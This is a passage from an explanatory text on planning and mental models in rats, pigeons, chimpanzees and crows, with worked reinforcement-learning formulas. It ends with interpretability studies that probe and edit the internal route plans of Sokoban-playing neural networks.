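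Historians disagree about how much Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the 1948 article as an early theory of mental representations badly distorts it. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) agrees that this reading of his early work is anachronistic but argues that Tolman's own wording encouraged it. In one early passage, Tolman suggested that a superior type of organism might represent the results of its next act, then of the act after that, and so on through "a whole chain of successive representations". Craik later proposed a similar idea.

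### Two ways to learn a maze

Both sides' theories now have precise mathematical versions. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) match habits with model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning, the two kinds of reinforcement learning that the lock example illustrated.

A simple model-free learner keeps a number V for each place, its estimate of how much reward will follow. Every time it moves on, it updates the number:

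V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V).

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, V′ is its estimate for the place it has reached, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how well things are now going and how well the learner expected them to go. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the learner corrects at each step.

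Suppose a learner of this kind runs Tolman and Honzik's maze, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After ten days without food, every V is zero. On day 11 it finds food worth 10, and V for the last junction rises to 5. Nothing else changes, because each earlier junction led to a place whose V was still zero. On day 12, V for the junction before last rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The rise in V moves back one junction per run, so it takes 14 runs to reach the first junction, whereas the rats needed only one run with food.

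Faster versions of the rule share the credit among all recent choices. But on day 11 the rats in the third group made about 16 wrong turns before they reached the food, and these versions would have credited those turns too.

A model-based learner instead records the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in place s leads to place s′, and how much reward each place holds. To choose an action, it calculates

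Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum covers every place s′ that might come next, R(s′) is the reward there, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action from there. The unfed rats could have learned the probabilities P during their ten days of wandering. When food appears, only one R has to change, and the calculation applies the change to every junction at once.

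Learning that one event follows another doesn't require a complex brain. Godfrey-Smith points out that a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it, and that researchers have found this ability in many more kinds of animals than the ability to learn from the consequences of their own actions. A model-based learner can also string such predictions together and choose actions by their predicted results.

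Latent learning fits the model-based account well, but Hull's later theory could explain it without a map. The rats that never found food still went from about 30 wrong turns to 16, so something in the maze was probably rewarding them, perhaps being let out at the end. In Hull's theory, an animal may already have a habit that shows only weakly until a strong incentive brings it out, as the food on day 11 could have done. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, counts it as an error to say that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning doesn't need reinforcement.

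Changing what the food is worth gives a cleaner test. Suppose a rat at a junction can turn left for cheese, worth 10, or right for grain, worth 6. After enough trials, a model-free learner and a model-based learner both turn left. The model-free learner has stored a value of 10 for turning left and 6 for turning right, while the model-based learner has stored which food each turn leads to and what each food is worth.

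Now the rat eats cheese in its home cage until it can't stand any more, so the cheese is worth 0. Back at the junction, the model-based learner recalculates, gets 0 for left and 6 for right, and turns right. The model-free learner hasn't turned left since the cheese lost its value, so it still has its stored values of 10 and 6 and turns left. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for turning left drops to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.9 on successive trips, so it makes five trips to the cheese before it prefers the grain.

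### Food that the animal no longer wants

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson carried out a test of this kind at Cambridge in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind free. The researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others after they ate the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food, so they could not learn as a model-free learner does, by getting the food they now associated with illness. The rats made ill after eating the earned food pressed less than the others, which suggests that they knew which food the lever had produced.

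Adams found a year later that this depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. It seems that with practice the rats stopped using what they knew about the outcome, and pressing the lever became a habit in Thorndike's sense.

A food can also gain value. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. The researchers later deprived the rats of salt and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. The rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than those that had worked for water, which shows that they had noticed the salt before they needed it.

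A newer method compares each animal with itself. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they drank that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they drank a different flavour. The mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Since they drank similar amounts both times, a full stomach doesn't explain the difference.

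Brain studies suggest that the two kinds of control are at least partly physically distinct. Both depend on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to its outer upper part, the dorsolateral striatum, still respond to a change in the food's value after long training. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial part instead makes habits appear early.

In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed that rats can keep a mental map of a maze even after they start acting out of habit. Their rats learned to walk up one arm of a plus-shaped maze and turn into a side arm for food. The researchers then started them from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned where the food was would now turn the other way, while one that had learned only the movement would make the same turn and end up in the wrong arm. After about a week of training, most rats went to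 the right place. After about two weeks, most repeated the movement, but they went to the right place again when the researchers numbed part of their striatum.

The amount of training needed to form a habit depends on the reward schedule. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats worked on two levers that each produced a different food. After extensive training, the rats still took account of a food's lost value if each lever had delivered food about every 90 seconds, but not if it had done so about every 15 seconds. But rats on the richer schedule had also received more food during training, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the schedule or the amount of food mattered.

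The evidence on people is less consistent. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan review, people who had trained extensively kept responding for a food they no longer wanted, as overtrained rats do. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. People with three days of extra training reduced their pressing just as much as people with less training.

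The devaluation can also be too weak. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but still wants a few more has a good reason to keep pressing for them. An immediate change in behaviour is therefore strong evidence of a model, but continued pressing is only weak evidence of a habit.

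### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives each animal only one or two chances to show how it chooses. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced a task that can separate the two kinds of learning from trial to trial. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (2021) uses a version with a story about space travel. A person chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to one planet 70% of the time (the common transition) and to the other 30% of the time (the rare transition). On the planet, the person chooses between two aliens, each of which may pay out money. The chance that each alien will pay drifts between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

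Suppose rocket A usually goes to the red planet, but this time lands on the purple one, where an alien gives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A led to a reward. A model-based learner switches to rocket B, because it reasons that the purple planet is now the better place to go and that B usually goes there.

Daw and colleagues found both tendencies in people's choices. They also scanned the participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the same proportions as the person's choices. Many researchers had interpreted this activity as a purely model-free prediction error. The finding counts against a neat division in which one part of the brain runs the habits and another does the planning.

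Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody adapted the task for rats in 2017. A rat poked its nose into one of two ports, and each choice made its usual reward port available 80% of the time and the other reward port 20% of the time. The rats behaved mostly like model-based learners. When the researchers temporarily silenced the dorsal hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, the rats' choices showed less planning.

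These results are hard to interpret, partly because planning barely increases the reward. Suppose the best alien on the purple planet gives a reward 70% of the time and the best one on the red planet 30%. Rocket B then wins with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and rocket A with probability 0.42. Someone who always picks the right rocket wins 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who picks by tossing a coin. The gap between the planets is usually smaller than this. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found in simulations that planning didn't improve performance on the original task. People who seem to rely on habit may just have noticed that thinking harder doesn't help.

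A habit can also look like planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner can pass the test with a few fixed rules, such as "if the last reward came from the purple planet, choose rocket B". After thousands of trials, a rat could learn such rules from reward alone. It would then switch rockets after a rare transition without predicting where either rocket would go. This is a serious concern for the rat version because rats need a lot of training to learn the task.

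Planning can also look like habit. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people much fuller instructions, including a story that explained the rare transitions, and their choices were almost entirely model-based. Many participants in earlier studies may have been planning with a wrong model of the task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) raises another possibility, that people may store a rocket and an alien as a single sequence and repeat the whole sequence after a reward. They would then seem to repeat the rocket out of habit, even if they had chosen the sequence by working out where it would lead.

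### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

Behaviour alone cannot settle these questions, so researchers have looked for planning in the brain while it happens. Early psychologists noticed that rats at a junction sometimes stop and look back and forth before choosing, and called this vicarious trial and error. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats that do it more learn better, rats do it less with practice, and damage to the hippocampus abolishes it.

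The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers who know each cell's spot can work out the rat's position from which cells are firing. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish did this while rats paused at a junction. At times the decoded position moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other, while the rat stood still. This is among the closest observations we have of an animal trying out an action without taking it.

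But the sweeps don't prove that the rat compares the arms and picks the better one. In 2021 Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues studied replay, a related kind of activity in which place cells fire in rapid sequences while the rat rests or eats. In their task, the replayed places tended to be ones where the rat had found food earlier or that it hadn't visited recently, and they didn't predict where it would go next. This suggests that replay helps maintain memories.

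Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues (2023), who put rats in a virtual arena and connected the display to the rats' place cells. The rats learned to move themselves, or an object, to a goal by activating the cells for that location, without walking there. A rat can therefore call up the representation of a distant place on purpose. The experiment doesn't show that rats use this ability to choose a route in a maze, but it makes that much more plausible.

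### Between a habit and a map

The division into model-free and model-based learning leaves out some possibilities. The best known is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. The learner stores, for each place s, a forecast M(s, s′) of how often it will soon visit each other place s′, with later visits counting for less. It also stores the reward R(s′) at each place. The value of a place is then

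V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′).

The learner can acquire M with the same kind of update that a model-free learner uses, and it never has to work through a route step by step.

In the cheese and grain example, this learner has stored that turning left leads to cheese. When the cheese loses its value, the product for turning left drops to 0 and the learner turns right at once, so it passes the devaluation test without planning. Now suppose the rat still likes cheese, but the experimenter swaps the two foods and carries the rat straight to the end of each arm to show it the change. The model-based learner combines "right leads to the right arm" with "the right arm now has cheese" and turns right. The successor learner turns left and finds grain, because it hasn't travelled from the junction since the swap and its forecast from there is out of date.

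In 2017 Ida Momennejad, Samuel Gershman and colleagues found that people adapted better when the rewards had changed than when the routes had changed. A pure model-based learner would adapt equally well to both changes, and a pure successor learner would fail to adapt to the new routes, so the participants probably used a mix of the two strategies.

In the same year Kimberly Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that the hippocampus stores forecasts of this kind. When a rat repeatedly runs the same way along a track, its place cells start to fire slightly before it reaches their usual spots. This makes sense if a cell's firing can mean that the rat will soon be at a spot, and not only that it is there now. If they are right, some of the evidence for a map in the hippocampus is instead evidence for stored forecasts. It's less clear how a stored forecast would produce activity that sweeps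 down one arm and then the other.

Researchers also dispute what a habit is. Thorndike's second law, the law of exercise, holds that mere repetition strengthens a response. He thought repetition could never be enough by itself, because an animal often repeats a useless movement many times before it finds the one that works. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued that habits may nevertheless come from repetition alone. On their account, a goal-directed process finds the right action first, and repetition then makes it automatic. In that case a habit wouldn't store any value, and the model-free formula would describe it incorrectly.

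### Rats on the four-step scale

A habit formed by repetition alone is a fitted response, much like a reflex the animal has acquired itself. The model-free learner's V is a tracking state because it follows how well things have gone in a place and can be wrong, as it was about the cheese. A successor learner also predicts which places will follow, but only for the way it usually behaves. The model-based learner has a simulator because it can work out the result of a route it has never taken in full.

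Rats that respond at once to devaluation must at least predict what an action will bring. Given this evidence, the sweeps in the hippocampus, and the shortcuts if the lamp doesn't explain them, rats probably have a simulator for familiar surroundings. Craik's followers would say that a rat thinks when it uses the simulator and not when it acts from habit, so the same rat might think one day and not two weeks later. On Dennett's tower, it would move between the Popperian and Skinnerian floors. None of these experiments tests for a self-model.

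Simon and Campbell could cite the rat that looks back and forth at the junction. If the sweeps of hippocampal activity guide its choice, its thinking is trial and error in the hippocampus. Brooks's principle of using the world as its own model works badly in a maze with curtains, because the rat can't sense what lies ahead, although a well-trained rat can get through by following a habit at each junction.

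The view that models exist only in an observer's description is harder to defend for rats than for thermostats. Two rats can press a lever equally often while the food is worth having. When it loses its value, one presses less and the other carries on. Damage to either of two neighbouring parts of the striatum changes which way a rat responds. These differences are in the rats, even if an observer chooses what to call them.

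## Chimpanzees and crows facing a new problem

The evidence that rats have a simulator comes mostly from mazes and levers they already knew. A new problem should reveal more about whether an animal understands what it is doing, but the animal might also solve it by luck, by quick trial and error, or because it learned something similar when nobody was watching. Tests of AI agents in unfamiliar games, discussed below, have the same difficulty.

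Researchers look mainly for three signs of understanding. One is success on the first attempt, before any reward could have shaped the behaviour. Another is transfer to altered versions of the problem, because an animal that knows why a trick works should notice when a change matters. The third is choosing a step whose effect is out of sight. Some birds can pull up food that hangs from their perch on a string. A 2013 paper in *Animal Cognition* suggests that they may rely on immediate visual feedback rather than insight, as biologists once thought. Each pull brings the food visibly closer, much as the display on the lock shows the solver that a switch is right.

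### Köhler's chimpanzees

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. In his best-known test, he hung a banana out of reach and left a wooden crate about two and a half metres away. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. After pacing for several minutes, one of them suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot below the banana, jumped from it and tore the banana down.

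*The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, reports that almost all of the chimpanzees solved the problem with one box, and one learned to stack up to four. All of them eventually used a stick to rake in a banana from outside the cage, but only two discovered that they could push one rod into the end of another to make a longer tool.

Köhler was most impressed by how suddenly the solutions came. A chimpanzee would often stop, then carry out the whole solution in one smooth run, whereas Thorndike's cats had improved gradually. He thought the animal had gained what he called insight, a new way of seeing the situation in which a stick on the floor became something to rake with.

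Köhler didn't know what his chimpanzees had done with boxes and sticks before he tested them, and such experience turned out to matter. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch gave a raking problem to young chimpanzees, most of which had little experience with sticks, and most failed. After three days of playing with sticks, they all solved it quickly.

### Pigeons that push boxes

Robert Epstein, a psychologist then at Harvard, went further and gave his animals the relevant experience himself. He chose pigeons because they don't normally push objects towards a target or climb on things to reach other things. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) describes how the team taught these skills separately, using food as a reward. Each bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, wherever the spot was. At other times, with the box fixed in place, it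 learned to climb onto the box and peck a toy banana overhead. The researchers also left each bird with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it.

They then hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each bird pushed the box towards the banana, stopped underneath it, climbed up and pecked. A fourth bird took 24 minutes and succeeded only after the researchers dimmed their bright filming lights. A fifth, which had never learned that flying at the banana was useless, tried that for several minutes before solving the problem.

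Six other birds had missed part of the training. Two had never learned to climb, and they gave up after stretching towards the banana. Two had never learned to push, and they didn't push the box. The last two had learned to push but not towards anything, so they pushed the box all over the floor. One of them happened to stop in the right place after 14 minutes.

Epstein and colleagues attributed the successes to what they called automatic chaining, in which each action produces the situation that triggers the next. Once the box was under the banana, the bird saw the scene in which climbing had earned it food, so it climbed. They couldn't fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. In Epstein's *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), a bird combined four skills, including opening a door to get to the box.

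Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in Pigeons*, tested whether pigeons understood what the box was for. They first repeated Epstein's experiment with two birds. One solved the problem on its first test, in 166 seconds. The other pushed the box around for 20 minutes without success, then solved the problem in 128 seconds after more training. The researchers then offered the birds two boxes, one that a pigeon could stand on and one that it couldn't. The birds had earned the same rewards with both. A bird that understood the problem would have pushed the box it could stand on, but these pigeons pushed both and showed no preference.

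A sudden, smooth solution on the first attempt isn't enough to show understanding. This weakens Köhler's test more than it weakens the case that his chimpanzees understood, since nobody had trained them on the parts of the solution and they might have chosen the right box.

### From watching a cause to using it

Suppose the wind shakes a branch and some fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will expect fruit the next time it's windy. Another kind of animal might realise that it could shake the branch itself. Godfrey-Smith uses this example to distinguish learning a pattern from understanding a cause.

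Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, tested this ability in two-year-old children and New Caledonian crows, which make their own hooked tools in the wild. A clear box had a piece of meat on a platform inside. If a block fell on the platform, the platform turned and the meat dropped out. In half the trials the block was on a ledge inside the box, with a second piece of meat tied to it. When a crow pulled at this meat, it knocked the block onto the platform by accident and got both pieces. In the other trials the block was on the ground outside, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the correct one of six holes, which it had never done.

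Five crows had 100 trials of each kind. They got the meat every time the block was on the ledge, but none of them ever put the block into the box from outside. By the end they had stopped touching it. The children played for a marble instead of meat, and 16 of the 22 succeeded. One succeeded on the first trial, before seeing the block fall, so the researchers excluded that child from the analysis. The other 15 needed about six trials on average, including three or four in which they saw the effect of the falling block.

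The crows were physically capable of the task. Three other birds learned it when the researchers rewarded each small step, starting with the block on the ledge and gradually moving it to the ground. This took about 112 trials on average.

It is harder to say how far the result extends beyond these five birds. The children sat on a carer's lap while an adult urged them to get the ball, and they had probably pushed many objects through holes at home. Of the 14 successful children the researchers analysed closely, five had first tried a wrong hole, so they may have been using trial and error. Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues call the conclusion about crows premature in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* (2015).

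Part of their disagreement concerns an experiment that Auguste von Bayern published in 2009. Her crows learned to push down a platform with their beaks to get food. When she moved the platform out of reach, they dropped stones on it. Taylor and colleagues reply that those crows had felt the platform give way under their beaks, while the crows in the 2014 test only saw one object hit another. That is a real difference, but a crow that uses a stone in place of its beak has still done more than repeat a rewarded movement.

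### Altered versions of the problem

*How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016) reports on a version of the stone-dropping task in which crows could choose between light and heavy objects. Crows that spontaneously dropped objects were as likely to choose ones too light to move the platform as heavy ones. Perhaps they had learned that something must touch the platform, but not that it must push hard enough.

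In *Folk Physics for Crows?* (2020), Alex Taylor, who led the 2014 experiment, sees the same pattern in another task. Crows had to pull food along a tube without letting it fall into a hole, and three of six learned to do this. Those three still succeeded when the researchers removed irrelevant features, such as the hole's blue rim, or even replaced the tube with a table that had a hole in it. But they failed when a tube had two holes and only one had a base that would trap the food. The crows seem to have learned to avoid holes without working out what makes a hole a trap.

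Taylor warns against drawing firm conclusions from failures, though, because small changes in a test can reverse its result. In one task, the birds drop stones into a tube of water to raise a floating reward. In the hardest version, the U-tube, stones dropped into one tube raise the water in another because the two connect out of sight. Crows performed at chance on this version in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014). In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (2014), Logan, Jelbert and colleagues altered the apparatus and reported the first non-human animal to solve it. Crows also ignored weight when they dropped objects, but a 2019 experiment that Taylor cites found that they could judge an object's weight by watching it move in a breeze.

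### Tools behind a screen

Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, tested the remaining sign, which is choosing a step whose effect is out of sight. They put three pieces of apparatus behind a wooden screen with separate compartments, so a crow could see only one at a time. One was a tube containing a stone, which a stick could pull out. Another was a tube containing a second stick. The third was a box with meat on a collapsing platform, which only a falling stone could release.

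The crow first looked into every compartment. Then the experimenter gave it a short stick. The crow had to use the stick to pull out the stone and then carry the stone to the meat, while ignoring the other stick. In another version, the crow started with a stone and needed a stick to get the food.

To pass, a crow had to get 16 of 20 trials right. A crow choosing at random between two options would do this well about once in 170 attempts. Of the 14 crows, 11 eventually passed the version that started with a stick. Four of them made no more than five errors, and one got all 20 trials right. Only four passed the version that started with a stone, perhaps because crows use sticks in the wild but not stones.

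Some of the crows might have been carrying the stick to an apparatus and only then deciding what to do. So for the last eight birds, the researchers counted it as an error if a crow took a tool to one apparatus and then left for another without using it.

A crow could still solve both versions with a simple rule, which is to take the tool it has to wherever the other kind of tool is. So in the second experiment Gruber and colleagues mixed in trials where the crow started with a stone and the meat was already on a platform that the stone could trigger. In these trials, a crow following the rule would go and fetch a useless stick. Four of eight crows passed the mixed test, two of them within 26 trials in total. The crow with the perfect score in the first experiment was among the four that failed.

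In a third experiment, both pieces of apparatus held the same tool, and the crow had to pick the one that its current tool could open. All three crows tested passed when they started with a stick, scoring 18, 17 and 16 out of 20. This adds less than it seems to, since a crow could get the first step right just by knowing that sticks go into tubes.

Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead while using tools, and they say the crows can act as Popperian creatures. The psychologist Jennifer Vonk disputed this in 2019. The crows had already learned which tool works on which apparatus, and in training they made an average of about 31 errors each while learning to fetch a tool from separate compartments. As with Epstein's pigeons, most parts of the solution were familiar.

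But the pigeons could see the box and the banana throughout, so each push visibly brought the two closer together. The crows had to choose their first step while the meat was out of sight, and automatic chaining doesn't easily explain how they chose correctly. They might have learned a more complicated set of rules from the rewards, as a rat might in the two-step task, but they had only 26 trials, spread over three kinds of problem, to do so. The second experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence of planning in about half of a small group of birds.

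Later work supports this, again with few birds. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), crows saw the researchers set up an apparatus and afterwards chose an object to use on it. Three of the four birds changed their choice according to what they had seen, but five others had failed the initial training. Crows can also join objects into a tool, which only two of Köhler's chimpanzees managed. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), eight birds that had never done this were given pieces too short to reach some food. Four joined pieces together, and one made tools of three and four parts. The researchers say direct reward can't explain this, but they don't know what does.

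### Is insight trial and error in the head?

Donald Campbell thought that Köhler had described trial and error without recognising it. In a 1960 paper, he applied his principle of blind variation and selective retention to creative thought. Shortcuts such as vision, memory and thought save animals from trying everything with their bodies. But Campbell argued that these shortcuts came from earlier blind trials, and that each one contains blind trials of its own.

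He compared this to a ship's radar. A captain in fog could look for the harbour entrance by sailing in one direction after another. Radar instead sweeps a beam in all directions. This search is just as blind, but a wasted pulse does much less harm than a wrecked ship. In the same way, a chimpanzee that sits still before moving a crate may be trying out arrangements in its head and rejecting them.

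*The Development and Functioning of Thought* applies this argument to a geometry puzzle that Köhler used. A rectangle sits inside a circle, with one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the circle, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. The answer is obvious once somebody draws the second diagonal, which is a radius of the circle, because the two diagonals of a rectangle are equal. Köhler wondered why anyone would think of drawing that line before knowing that it would help. According to the chapter, the brain produces one rearrangement after another until it recognises one that works.

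Popper made a similar point in his 1977 Darwin lecture at Cambridge, when he spoke of hypotheses dying in our place. A person can state a false expectation, find the mistake and give it up, whereas an animal that can only act on it may die as a result.

People and chimpanzees don't try things at random, and Campbell never claimed that they do. He preferred the word "blind" partly for this reason. Köhler's chimpanzee, for example, didn't try every action it was capable of to get the banana. If a solver knows that exactly five of the ten switches on the lock should be up, only 252 settings are left instead of 1,024, and the average number of tries falls from 512.5 to 126.5. The solver's guesses are not random over all the settings, but they are still blind to the outcome, because the solver can't tell which of the 252 will work.

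This reply saves Campbell's theory but makes it nearly true by definition, since any search for an unknown answer then counts as blind. Much of the difference between a clever solver and a stupid one lies in narrowing 1,024 settings to 252. Campbell argues that earlier blind trials provided the knowledge needed to do this.

Godfrey-Smith gives a reason to doubt that this is always true. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Hebb's rule is enough for this, and the dog doesn't have to try out wrong guesses about the bell.

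Animals can even revise what they have learned in this way. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and later an unsweetened lime drink. They then preferred orange more strongly than rats that were given sweet lime instead, as if they had concluded that the orange was the source of the sugar. Campbell could reply that natural selection built the brains that do this, and Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection comes first in that sense. But Campbell's claim would then be about where the ability to learn came from, and a rat can still learn something about orange without any blind variation.

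Trial and error in the head also needs a way to assess imagined actions, which is why Dennett required an "inner environment". When a chimpanzee imagines a crate in the wrong place, something in its brain has to work out that the banana would still be too high. Godfrey-Smith calls whatever does this an internal consequence-assessor. Popper's idea that our hypotheses can die in our place depends on it too, since something has to find out that they're false.

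Epstein (2009), in *Why Private Events Are Associative*, thinks that ordinary conditioning may be enough to assess imagined actions, without a model. An imagined action can act as a stimulus and bring up whatever the animal has learned to associate with it, pleasant or unpleasant. A creature that learns only by reward could then try out actions privately. Dennett had remarked that behaviourists never proved that pigeons aren't Popperian, and Epstein objects that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

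Epstein's mechanism would work for actions similar to ones the animal has already tried, but it is less useful when past rewards don't distinguish the options. Cook and Fowler's pigeons had the same history of reward with both boxes and treated the boxes alike. To choose the right box, they would have had to predict what would happen when they tried to stand on each one.

### Roads that branch

Godfrey-Smith criticizes Dennett's tower for applying the label "Popperian" too loosely. Dennett sometimes counted a creature as Popperian if it merely used information from its surroundings to filter which actions it tried first, and he accepted that fish meet this standard. Godfrey-Smith points out that classical conditioning would also be enough, since a learned signal can change what an animal does next without the animal predicting what the action will bring. He would reserve the label for animals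 that can work out the consequences of an action before performing it. He was sure only that people can do this, and thought some mammals and birds might. He was writing a year before Gruber and colleagues published their results.

He also doubts that the abilities beyond learning from reward form a single sequence. Honeybees can learn to choose the larger of two shapes and apply this rule to new sizes, even when the smaller shape looks more like the one they were previously rewarded for choosing. That takes some abstraction, but researchers haven't shown that bees understand causes. The two-year-olds used a cause without needing much abstraction. Some tortoises and stingrays can learn by imitation, which Dennett's tower places near the top, alongside language.

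The simplest kinds of learning do seem to come in an order, since every animal known to learn from the consequences of its actions can also learn associations. Above these, Godfrey-Smith draws a network in which paths separate and can join again. He thinks the insight Köhler described in chimpanzees is probably a mixture of causal reasoning, abstraction and trying things out mentally.

### Chimpanzees, crows and pigeons on the four-step scale

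Epstein's pigeons needed only tracking states, since the sight of the box and the banana was enough to prompt each step. The crows that passed Gruber and colleagues' second experiment probably have a limited simulator for using tools, which may leave out how heavy an object has to be. The two-year-olds probably have a simulator too, because most of them produced an effect by an action they had never performed. Köhler's chimpanzees are harder to classify because nobody knows what they had learned before. None of these experiments tested for a self-model.

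Craik's followers can point to the crows, which chose a first step for the sake of something they couldn't see. Campbell would say that the crows were running blind trials in their heads. The experiments don't rule this out, since such trials would also need a simulator. Brooks's approach fits the pigeons and the string-pulling birds, which can look at the world after every move instead of predicting it, but it fits the crows badly because the screen hid what they needed to see.

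The pigeons are a useful warning to those who think that models exist only in an observer's description. Epstein and colleagues reported that people who watched the films readily attributed human thoughts and emotions to the birds. That description fitted everything the birds did until Cook and Fowler added a second box.

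## A Sokoban player trained only by reward

Gruber and colleagues could only infer from their crows' choices that the birds were planning. Researchers can look inside a neural network to check for planning, and several groups have done this with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. These networks learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or method of planning, so any model inside them must have come from training.

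### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a small warehouse drawn on a grid. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a marked target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good. If the corner isn't a target, the level is lost, even though the player can keep moving. Unlike someone who flips the wrong switch on the lock, a Sokoban player often can't undo a mistake, or even notice it straight away.

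Memorising good moves doesn't work either. A level with 30 open squares and four boxes has about 700,000 possible positions, and the standard training set contains 900,000 levels. A learner that stored a separate value for each position would need more than 600 billion values, and they would be useless in a new level.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network whose memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The network has three layers, and each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move and keeps its memory between moves.

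The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step. The training is model-free and doesn't require the network to predict the next position. It makes moves more or less likely according to a prediction error, much like the one in the theory of a rat's habits.

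After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for a rival system with a built-in method for running simulations. The network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate was just 3.5 points lower on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers blocked its moves for a few steps at the start, giving it extra time to compute before acting.

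Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning. They chose to judge the network by its behaviour, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But a large set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, just as a few fixed rules can look like planning in the two-step task for rats.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. They guessed that it stores, for each square, whether it will later push a box off that square and in which direction. To test this, they trained a probe, a simple formula that takes the 32 numbers one layer holds for a square and chooses between "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never". They compared the probe's answers with what the network went on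 to do.

The probes did far better than similar formulas applied to the board itself, which suggests that the network had already worked out the routes. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. A second set of probes found the route the player would walk.

The arrows also showed routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. In one level, the network first had a direct route for a box, which was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers kept the network from moving for five steps, its decoded plan came closer and closer to what it later did.

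In a similar study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical level in the training set takes only about 30 steps to solve.

### Changing the plan

A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. You can tell how fast a car is going from the sound of its engine, but playing a recording of a faster engine wouldn't speed the car up. So researchers also change the stored route and check whether the moves change too, which is the test Li and colleagues favour.

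Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then edited the network's memory. They added the pattern of numbers that the probe associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route.

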